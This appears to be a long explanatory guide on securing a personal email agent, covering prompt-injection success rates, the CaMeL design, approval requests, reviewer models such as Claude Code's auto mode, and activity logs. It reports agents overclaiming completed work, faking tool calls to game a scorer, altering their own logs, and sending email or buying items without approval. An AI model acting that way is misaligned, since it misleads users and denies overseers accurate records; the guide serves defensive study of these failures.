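| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, one attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, no added safeguards | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, safeguards on | 0% in 129 scenarios |

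The added safeguards check what the model reads for injected instructions, and a separate classifier reviews risky actions before they run. No attack succeeded against them in 129 scenarios, which is encouraging, but that result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of a little over 2%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites the result alongside OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

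Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but adds a reservation about malicious instructions. Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figure of 97.13% robustness against instructions hidden in outside content. This figure can't be compared with Anthropic's rates because the tests differ.

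The companies' own tests may also miss attacks that others find. PromptArmor, a security company, claims in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider in simulated office work. Both PromptArmor and the model companies have a commercial interest in their findings.

Older attack success rates varied widely with the setting and the number of attempts. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For Anthropic's browser extension, the initial rates in August 2025 were 23.6% without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them. These figures no longer describe current models, but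 repetition still matters because an attacker can send Maya more than one email.

Users can't infer how well a model resists attackers from how well it keeps to their instructions, or the reverse. In AuthorizationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less often than Claude Sonnet 5 at the high reasoning setting, but in the Gray Swan test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more than three times as often as attacks on Claude Sonnet 5.

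These rates apply only when someone is attacking, so none of them is the chance that Maya's agent will be hijacked this year. In August, the security organisation OWASP ranked prompt injection as the greatest threat to language-model applications, although there had been few incidents (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). Attackers may become more interested as more people connect their mailboxes to agents.

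### Separating the reader from the sender

An agent's designer can also assume that some hostile messages will fool the model, and limit what the agent can do when that happens. One component reads outside text but has no tools, while another uses the tools but never receives that text. CaMeL, a research design from 2025, combines this separation with a plan that outside text can't change.

1. A "privileged" model receives Maya's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python before it has seen any messages.
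2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs information from a message, a "quarantined" model reads the message and returns a value. This model can't call tools.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks, before a tool call, whether the policy lets that value be used there.

If Maya asks the agent to enter this week's deadlines, the privileged model might write:

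```
messages = mail.search(since="Monday", sender=PROJECT_MANAGERS)
for message in messages:
    date = reader.extract(message, "delivery date")
    calendar.add_event("Deadlines", date)
```

If a message contains an instruction to forward her contracts, the worst the quarantined model can do is return a wrong date, because the program has no forwarding step and the message can't add one. Progent, by contrast, can widen its rules after reading outside text if the approver agrees.

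The check on data matters when the program does send something. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent confined to approved channels can still leak secrets in a plausible email if email is one of them. CaMeL can refuse to send such an email because of where the data came from. For instance, a policy could allow Maya's figures to go to an address she typed herself but not to one taken from a stranger's message.

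### What CaMeL costs

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used for Progent. It has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026). *AutoDojo* (2026) extends it with newly generated attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, the results were:

| Measure | No defence | CaMeL |
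|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| Success of AgentDojo's fixed attacks | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| Success of generated attacks | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| Tasks completed during fixed attacks | 40.1% | 30.8% |
| Tasks completed during generated attacks | 44.5% | 30.8% |

CaMeL stopped almost every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as it did without the defense. The gap was smaller under attack because the undefended agent then failed more of those tasks. A stronger model might write better programs and have a smaller drop in completed tasks, so this result for one small model doesn't show how large the drop would be in a current product.

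Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to plan for data it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent can look at a search result and work out its structure, but CaMeL's program needs that structure in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL was reasonably useful only after the researchers added a full description of each tool's output, which they regard as a modest, one-time job for the developer. CaMeL was also significantly slower than simple filters in the *ToolFence* (2026) tests, because the programs it writes are longer than an ordinary tool call.

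Like PAuth, CaMeL doesn't suit open-ended requests such as "keep my inbox under control", and it can't plan for the to-dos in Alice's email before anyone has read them. Maya also can't add CaMeL to a finished product herself. Willison notes that designs for application developers don't help users who mix tools on their own.

### Attacks that remain

Fixing the plan protects the sequence of actions but doesn't ensure that the information they use is true. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. They succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its data checks on. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter for injected instructions, detected none of the 108 false-data attacks, although it caught 326 of 935 ordinary injections.

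In Maya's mailbox, such an attack could be an invoice with the wrong account number. If she has asked the agent to pay the invoice, the plan correctly includes a payment and takes the account number from the email. A policy that allows payments only to accounts she has paid before would stop the attack, but it would also hold up the first payment to every new supplier.

The Rule of Two leaves a similar gap. An agent that can only read and summarise can't send Maya's contracts to anyone, but a hostile message can still distort the summary. Meta lists false information in the agent's answer among the lesser harms that its rule doesn't prevent. If Maya reads in the summary that a client has changed the bank account for a refund, she may make the transfer herself, without the agent taking any action.

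## Approval before an action, by the person or by a second model

The "ask" line in Maya's policy depends on approval requests, and so does Meta's Rule of Two when a person has to supervise the agent. A request protects Maya only if it shows what will happen and she reads it. A second model can make some of these decisions for her, but it also makes mistakes.

### An email sent without asking

The investor Katie Jacobs Stanton tested the personal agent Instinct in August 2026, when it was open only to invited users. In a post reproduced in Captain Compliance's *Instinct's AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox*, she wrote that it had sent "an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first". She said that one unauthorized action can reset trust to zero. She told the agent that it had broken her trust, and she disconnected her mailbox.

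Stanton doesn't say what she had asked the agent to do or whether any setting required it to check with her, so it's unclear from her account whether a control failed or none existed. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*, the company behind Instinct later said it took early users' security concerns seriously and had made changes to prevent some actions.

Disconnecting the mailbox can stop an agent from sending more email but can't recall what it has already sent, so the check has to come before the action. The harness has to perform the check because an instruction to ask first can fail, as Summer Yue found with her inbox.

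### What the request has to show

Suppose a project manager called Jonas asks Maya to translate a 40-page brochure, and her agent asks for approval to reply. The request "Reply to Jonas about the brochure?" leaves out almost everything she needs to know. A good request has five parts.

| Part | What Maya should see | A mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Send this email now" | She wanted a draft |
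| Recipients | Every full address, including those in copy | Jonas's client has joined the thread |
| Content | The whole text, and attachments she can open | The reply promises the work by Friday |
| Cost | The total, and whether it recurs | A free trial becomes a paid subscription |
| Reason | The agent's explanation, with a link to Jonas's message | Jonas asked a question and the agent read it as an order |

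The harness should fill in the first four parts from the tool call it is about to run. If the model writes them instead, Maya approves the model's summary but the harness runs the call, and the two may differ. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to get a dangerous action approved.

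The approval request should label the reason for the action as the agent's own words, because only the model can supply it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human approval is meaningful only if the person can see independently what the agent is doing. For Maya, that means opening Jonas's message herself.

Improving how an agent's work is displayed may not improve people's decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and feel more confident in their judgement, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

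### Binding approval to the details

Maya approves a reply that offers Jonas the brochure in two weeks. Before the reply goes out, Jonas writes that he needs the brochure by Friday, and the agent revises the draft. If the harness has recorded only that Maya approved "the reply to Jonas", it will send the revised promise without her having seen it.

The harness can prevent this by storing a fingerprint of the approved call, a short code computed from the tool's name and all its arguments. Changing a word, an address or an attachment changes the code. Just before sending, the harness recomputes the code and, if the two don't match, prompts Maya for a new approval. It should also accept each one-time approval only once, let it expire after a set period, and treat silence as a refusal.

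Some details aren't final when Maya answers. A shop may add a delivery charge at the last step, so the request should state a maximum total, which the harness then compares with the total at checkout. Tying her approval to a specific action is hardest in a browser, where the harness may detect only a click and the page can change after she approves.

Maya may also want to correct a draft instead of accepting or refusing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. "User confirmation" is a simple approval, while "return of control" lets the person change the details or add information first. If Maya edits the reply, the harness should send her exact text, without having the model write it out again.

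### Once, for a session, or standing

A one-time approval covers a single call, such as the reply to Jonas. A session approval covers similar calls until a piece of work ends, such as archiving a list of newsletters that Maya has looked through. A standing approval, like the one for toner up to $80, lasts until she withdraws it. The longer an approval lasts, the more precisely it has to describe what it covers, because she won't see the individual actions.

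A session also needs a clear end, because a cloud agent's session could last longer than Maya expects. "Until these 31 newsletters are archived" or "for the next hour" is clearer than "for this session".

People tend to make standing approvals too broad. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets programmers write rules for commands it may run without asking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written such a rule, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allowed the agent to run any Python program. Because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, Anthropic considers such a rule practically the same as allowing every command. Maya would make the same mistake by giving standing approval for "clicks in the browser".

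### Which of Maya's actions need a request

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. It also recommends that designers choose an explicit form of oversight, which may differ for each, for payments, deletion, credentials, permission changes and messages to outsiders.

In most of Maya's cases, the need for approval depends on whether she can reverse the action herself and whether it reaches anyone else. If she can reverse it and nobody else notices, the agent can usually go ahead without approval.

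| Action | Can Maya reverse it? | Does it reach others? | Suitable approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive a newsletter | Yes | No | Standing |
| Save a draft | Yes | No | Standing |
| Enter a deadline without guests | Yes, if she notices an error | No | Standing |
| Delete mail permanently | No | No | None, because her policy forbids it |
| Invite a client to a meeting | Partly, since the client has already seen it | Yes | Once |
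| Reply to a client | No | Yes | Once, with the full text |
| Acknowledge files from two regular project managers | No | Yes | Standing, within her policy's limits |
| Order one black toner for up to $80 | Perhaps, by cancelling or returning it | Yes | Standing |
| Order anything else, or start a subscription | Perhaps | Yes | Once |
| Use a password-reset link | Not reliably | Yes, another company's system | Once |

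Maya has chosen to make exceptions for the acknowledgements and the toner. Both reach other people, but narrow limits keep the likely damage small. The agent has to ask before going outside those limits.

Requiring approval works poorly for reading email, because reading changes nothing in the mailbox but can be a step towards a more consequential action. Captain Compliance reports that another Instinct tester, Anita Kirkovska, was worried when the agent took a sign-up code from her email to complete a restaurant booking. Asking for approval to open each message would be too disruptive, but the harness could require it before the agent uses a code or reset link.

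The agent should ask when an instruction is ambiguous, even if the action is easy to reverse. If Maya says "clear Friday", answering one question is less work for her than restoring cancelled appointments. AuthorizationBench found fewer oversteps in runs where the agent consulted the user, although this doesn't prove that asking was the cause.

### How carefully people read requests

People who receive many approval requests tend to stop reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that Perplexity and Anthropic both called it a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person for approval.

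Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests, and the company's August 2026 article gives a figure of 97%. Neither figure proves that users were careless, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of the proposed commands if 97% were acceptable.

Anthropic also commissioned a more direct test of attention. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

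The testers weren't working on their own projects or risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than Maya would be with her clients. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it used the study to support replacing manual approval with its own reviewer model. The drop over the session is harder to explain by the artificial setting alone, since that was the same at the start and the end.

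#### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, calculated what such fatigue would mean for the number of requests. The test set contained 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to include many hard cases. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A language model gave most of the unclear ones a risk score, and actions above a chosen threshold went to a simulated person. That person's reliability at the *ℓ*th request was:

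*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

*C* is the number of requests the person can handle before tiring. If *C* is 25, she judges the first 25 requests perfectly. At the 45th she catches 60% of dangerous actions, and from the 65th on she catches only 20%.

An agent that asks for approval too rarely may take dangerous actions without asking, while one that asks too often wears the reviewer out, and the best setting was between the two.

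| Capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through when asking about all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that the shape of this result follows from the assumption that people tire in this way. The simulation provides no evidence of how fast real people tire. Even at the best settings, most actions still require approval, because the test set is unusually dangerous and the risk scores were poor at separating good actions from bad. Maya should get far fewer requests on an ordinary day.

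An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, a system that asked for approval of 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A system that asked for approval of 26% let none through until there were about 100 routine actions. A stranger could try this on Maya by sending dozens of trivial enquiries, each producing a reply for her to approve.

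People may also disagree about which actions should need approval. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. The reviewers were simulated, but their disagreement illustrates why one provider's list of risky actions won't suit every user.

#### Approving a plan

A user can instead approve a plan before the work starts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests, according to Anthropic. This suggests that they engage more with plans than with individual requests. The gap doesn't measure how many dangers they notice, since they may reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently.

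Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four forms of oversight with 48 participants, who supervised agents on live websites. The forms differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the forms that used plans, but these forms did not improve participants' success at stopping such actions as much once they were visible. Whether participants intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that the moment needed their judgement. None of the four forms was best on every measure of the participants' experience.

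A plan therefore seems more useful for preventing bad actions than for helping a person catch them. If Maya approves "compare toner prices, then order the cheapest black cartridge", her approval shouldn't cover a subscription the agent finds along the way. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes interfaces that show the user such changes to the terms of the delegation so they can intervene, instead of asking about action after action. The harness would still need to detect these changes, which is easy for a price limit and hard for the tone of a letter.

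### What a reviewer model sees and decides

The best-documented reviewer model is the one in Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic has since made the default for many users. Auto mode works in several steps:

1. Fixed rules let some actions run without review, such as reading files and editing those inside the project. The user's own narrow permissions also still apply, but auto mode sets aside the broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program.
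2. For the remaining actions, the harness gives the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations and the results of earlier calls.
3. The reviewer makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
4. If it would block the action, it looks at the same material again and reasons at length before it decides.
5. The agent receives the reason for a block and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user.

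Removing the agent's explanations from what the reviewer sees keeps the agent from talking it into a bad decision. Removing the results of tool calls keeps out most text that an attacker could have planted. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer missed more oversteps when it saw the explanations and results. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

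The engineering article reports these error rates, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer:

| Test | Quick decision only | Both decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Oversteps missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 generated ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The longer reasoning removed most false alarms but also reversed some of the reviewer's correct blocks. The 17% figure is based on only 52 real oversteps, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic itself says auto mode arguably makes things worse for someone who now checks every action carefully.

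Few people seem to be that careful. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Another model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

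Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, to attack the reviewer. The share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. These attacks were malicious, so the 7% is weak evidence of how often the reviewer would miss a well-meaning agent exceeding its authority.

All these figures come from coding, and email poses a problem that coding mostly doesn't. Suppose Maya's agent proposes to send Jonas the reply "Yes, that works." Without Jonas's email, a reviewer that sees only Maya's messages and the tool call can't tell whether she is thanking him for a file or accepting a week's work. If the harness also shows the reviewer Jonas's email, it can judge the reply better, but a hostile sender can then try to influence the reviewer as well as the agent.

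### Errors the two models can share

A second model adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In most of the missed oversteps that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. In one case, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history. In others, it treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as consent to the new one.

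The agent and the reviewing model can easily make the same mistake, because both interpret the same instruction. "Keep my inbox under control" is no clearer to the reviewer than to the agent. Both may also lack a fact they need, such as that a thread contains the only copy of a contract. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* names ambiguous intent and missing context as reasons the reviewer may allow a risky action. Two models from one company probably also share much of their training and some habits of interpretation. A reviewer from another company might avoid some of these errors, but Anthropic's articles give no figures for such a pairing.

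The results with paid testers suggest that the commands the reviewer missed were also harder for people to recognise. Testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (about 15%), but only six of the 116 it allowed (about 5%). Together, the testers and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, just six more than the reviewer alone.

Binding each approval to a specific action prevents the models from making one of these errors. If the harness records that Maya approved one particular email, neither model has to judge whether her approval also covers the next one.

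### A day with 60 actions

An invented example helps compare the arrangements. In one day, Maya's agent proposes 60 actions: to read or search 34 times, archive 12 newsletters, save five drafts, make three calendar changes, send four emails, place one order and permanently delete one thread. Her policy is switched off, so only approvals can stop an action.

Three of these actions would overstep the agent's authority. One email promises a client a rush job, the deletion removes old correspondence, and one calendar change moves Maya's dentist appointment to make room for a deadline.

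If the harness requests approval only for outward or irreversible actions, Maya gets six requests, for the emails, the order and the deletion. These include two of the oversteps, but the agent moves the dentist's appointment without asking her.

Alternatively, a reviewer model screens all 60 actions and sends the suspicious ones to Maya for approval. If it catches 80% of oversteps and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate actions, it flags on average 2.4 of the three oversteps and 2.85 of the 57 legitimate actions. Maya then receives about five requests, and an average of 0.6 oversteps run without a request. The harness can also combine the two methods by asking Maya about the six outward or irreversible actions and having the reviewer screen the other 54.

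| Arrangement | Requests to Maya | Oversteps that run without a request | Oversteps that run in total if she refuses half of those she sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 60 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Ask about outward or irreversible actions | 6 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Reviewer model flags actions | 5.25 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Both combined | 9.45 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

If Maya is equally attentive in every arrangement, asking her about everything stops the most oversteps. The other arrangements can stop more only if she reads more carefully when she gets fewer requests. To match the 1.5 in the first row, she would have to refuse 75% of the oversteps among the six fixed requests, 63% of those the reviewer flags, or 54% in the combined arrangement.

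The evidence is mixed on whether people block fewer harmful actions as approval requests accumulate. Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands more than three times as often early in a session as after 50 requests. But in Yan's experiment, people who received ten requests blocked slightly fewer oversteps than those who received 18. Fatigue may have little effect at 18 requests and a large one at 60, but the two studies differ too much to establish that.

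The harness can also block what the reviewer flags, as auto mode usually does, instead of asking Maya. In her day, 0.6 oversteps would then run however tired she was, and the agent would have to find another route for about three legitimate actions. Blocking suits calendar changes and archiving better than emails to clients, because a missed promise does far more harm than a moved appointment and Maya wants to see the legitimate messages too. She could keep the six fixed requests and let the reviewer block suspicious actions among the other 54, leaving her six decisions a day.

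## Records that show what the agent did

If Maya answers six approval requests a day and a reviewer model screens the other 54 actions, she never sees most of what her agent does. An activity record lets her look at those actions afterwards. Without one, she would have to wait for someone else to notice a mistake.

Several users of the new agents learned what their agent had done only after the fact. According to Boston 25 News' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, Matt Robb of Toronto let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Without his knowledge, the agent accepted an offer, gave the buyer his home address and wrote "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer arrived. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* reports that Shane Mac learned from an employee that his Grok Bot agent had posted his bank balances in the company's Slack.

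### Five tests for a record

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, assess three ways to make agents more visible: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They distinguish visibility from explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular output. A log can show Maya that the agent opened a contract at 7:04, but not why it did so.

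For one person's accounts, full visibility means that the record passes five tests. Maya can try each of them herself.

| Test | How Maya can try it |
|---|---|
| The record covers reads as well as actions | She asks the agent to open one old message and do nothing else, then looks for that message in the record |
| The model can't write or alter it | She asks the provider where the record is stored and whether any of the agent's tools can reach it |
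| Each action has its instruction or approval attached | She picks an archived newsletter and looks for the rule that allowed the agent to archive it |
| The agent is distinguishable from the user | She archives one thread, has the agent archive another, and checks whether the record separates them |
| She can read it in the time she has | She times herself going through yesterday's entries |

Asking the agent to change a log entry is a poor test of whether it can, because an agent that declines may still be able to do it. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts. OpenClaw keeps daily logs that are meant only to be added to, but the agent can modify all its memory files, including those logs.

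Some agents have falsified records when they expected someone to check them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. Those agents were trying to game a scoring system, so the case is weak evidence of how often a mail assistant would falsify records. It is still a good reason for the harness to store its entries apart from any text the model produces.

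### What one entry should contain

Suppose Maya approves the reply that offers Jonas his brochure in two weeks, and the agent sends it. A good entry would look like this:

```
Time         3 November 2026, 09:42:17
Run          morning mail check
Actor        Maya's agent, through the Gmail connector
Call         mail.send
Recipients   jonas@agency.example; no copies
Content      full text, 412 characters; no attachments
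Read before  Jonas's message of 2 November, 16:05
             Maya's calendar, 3 to 17 November
             saved note: "brochures take ten working days"
Instruction  "Keep my inbox under control ... Show me
             anything before it goes to a client."
Rule         ask mail.send
Approval     Maya, 09:41:50, once, fingerprint 7c1e
Result       Gmail accepted the message, ID 19a4
Reason       "Jonas asked for a delivery date." (agent's words)
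```

As with an approval request, the harness can fill in every line except the reason. It records the call and the result separately because a request to send an email can fail. If Gmail had rejected the address, only the result line would show it. The message ID lets Maya find the email in her Sent folder, and the fingerprint shows that the text she approved was sent unchanged.

The "Read before" lines show what the agent had read when it wrote the reply. If ten working days turns out to be far too short, Maya can see that the agent had loaded an old note and correct the note.

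The harness should also log each call it refuses. Five refused deletions in one morning would suggest that the agent has misunderstood an instruction, even though no mail was deleted.

An entry this complete requires a connector. When the agent uses a browser, a screenshot taken just before each purchase or submission would supply much of the missing detail, but it would also capture whatever else was on the page.

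### Three accounts of the same day

Maya has three possible records of what the agent did: the harness's log, the logs of the services the agent used, and the summary the agent writes for her.

| | Harness's log | Service's own log | Agent's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | A program run by the agent's provider | Gmail, the shop or the bank | The model |
| What it can cover | Every call through the harness, including reads and refused calls | Changes in that one service, whichever software made them | Whatever the model includes |
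| What it tends to miss | Anything done with the same access token outside the harness | Maya's instructions and approvals, and often reads | Most individual steps |
| Who appears as the actor | The agent | Often just Maya, unless the token names the agent | The agent |

The harness's log is the most useful of the three because only the harness handles both Maya's approvals and the agent's calls. But it comes from the same company as the agent. If that company's systems mix up two customers' accounts, the harness's log may contain the same error, while a service's log doesn't depend on that company.

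For a private Gmail user, the Sent folder, labels and trash make up most of the service's log. An agent with gmail.modify can move its own sent messages to the trash, so the Sent folder may not show everything it sent. Card alerts that go straight to Maya's phone are better evidence, because the agent can't archive them.

### How accurately agents describe their own work

The agent's summary is the account Maya will read most often. It is also the least reliable.

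Smyth and colleagues tested this with OverclaimBench, in which agents review a set of files and report how they did it. The five scenarios include preparing a planning brief from a software team's backlog and auditing the security of a billing service. The tests covered twelve models and 1,140 runs. The researchers checked each transcript for text from every file, using a lenient standard that counted a file as touched if a single line unique to it appeared. All the files together fitted into each model's context window.

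In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely stated that it had covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The combined share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna, a sibling of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents gave these misleading reports even though the prompt had asked them to explain how they scoped the review.

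The false claims hid missed defects from users. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more (76.8%), but their users at least knew about the gap.

Passing work to helper agents improved the agent's coverage but did not make its reports more honest. When the researchers required six of the models to use helpers, 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

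These rates probably overstate how often the behaviour occurs in everyday work, because the team built demanding scenarios after simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce it. But the problem has persisted after at least one attempt to fix it. In 2025 the research lab Transluce investigated false claims that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 made about its own actions. OpenAI attributed these claims to graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts during training, and reported reducing them by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Among the later GPT-5.6 models' incomplete reviews, 93.6% were still misleading.

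Even an accurate summary leaves out most of the agent's work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports from real developers' sessions with logs kept by the software running the agents. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

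That figure makes summaries look worse than they are, because the study matched each claim to at most one action. "I archived twelve newsletters" would have counted as covering one of the twelve. But the result was also poor on a second measure. A model given only the report tried to list the types of action in the session, and its lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match.

Reports left out only slightly more, about 1.6 percentage points, when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a thin report was not a sign that the session had gone badly. Maya therefore can't use a vague summary as her cue to open the log.

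The study also found that an agent's report tended to match the log when the agent had followed its plan. The further the agent had departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. The study can't establish why. If Maya's agent set out to archive newsletters but deleted some, it would be more likely than usual to describe the archiving rather than the deletions.

The evidence from email is more limited. In several cases that Shapira and colleagues describe, agents reported that a task was complete when the system's state showed otherwise. For instance, agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. The study was a deliberate search for failures, so it provides examples but doesn't measure how often they occur.

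*Babysitting AI Agents* collected complaints from eight Reddit communities, mostly about coding. Of the 6,623 failures users described, 10.3% were agents misreporting what they had done. People choose what to post, so the share doesn't measure how common the problem is. The same researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, who considered the most severe types of failure the hardest to notice. Only one of the 14 people asked about exposure of private information had experienced it, possibly because users don't see such leaks happen.

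### Checking one source against another

Maya can compare her three sources in this order:

1. She takes the emails in her Sent folder since yesterday and looks for each message ID in the harness's log. An email without an entry is either one she sent herself or one that bypassed the harness.
2. She takes the log's entries for changes, such as new appointments and orders, and looks for each change in the service. A missing change means that the call failed, that somebody has since reversed it, or that the log is wrong.
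3. She compares the agent's summary with the log in both directions. A claim with no matching entry is unsupported, and an important entry with no matching claim is an omission.

An ordinary program can do the first two comparisons, because they only require matching IDs, dates and amounts. The third requires interpreting language, and a model may accept claims that the logs don't support. In a study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, a model checked 99 sampled claims against the logs and judged 67% supported, while a person reading the same logs found support for only 36%. The researchers deliberately sampled from different kinds of verdict, so neither figure estimates the share of true claims in general.

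Claims about outcomes need the most care. One coding agent reported "All tests pass" when the log contained no test run. Maya's agent could similarly write "Your toner is on its way" after filling the basket but not placing the order. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each such claim to the action that verified it. For the toner, the agent would include the shop's order number.

A service's record can also show a purchase that bypassed the approval system. Annica Benning, one of the users in Mint's report, asked her Instinct agent for alternatives to a swimsuit she had returned. It sent her an approval link, which she says she never accepted. Then the shop emailed her a confirmation for a bikini. By her account, the agent asks for approval when it pays with a credit card, but this purchase used store credit. Maya could have the shop send its confirmations to an address the agent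 can't reach, so that it can't archive them before she sees them.

### Why reads are the easiest to miss

Sending an email leaves a copy in the account, but reading a message changes nothing there. With gmail.readonly, the agent can't even mark a message as read, so a contract it has opened still looks unopened. Instinct did this kind of reading when it took the sign-up code from Anita Kirkovska's mailbox. She could see the restaurant booking, but a list of completed bookings wouldn't have shown where the code came from.

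Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees about unwanted actions by Muse, the company's AI agent. According to its report in The Straits Times, *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, one employee's agent reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She didn't recall giving it access and discovered that it had read the message only because of the reminder. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones, and Reuters reproduced the access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute. Meta says that Muse can use other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant.

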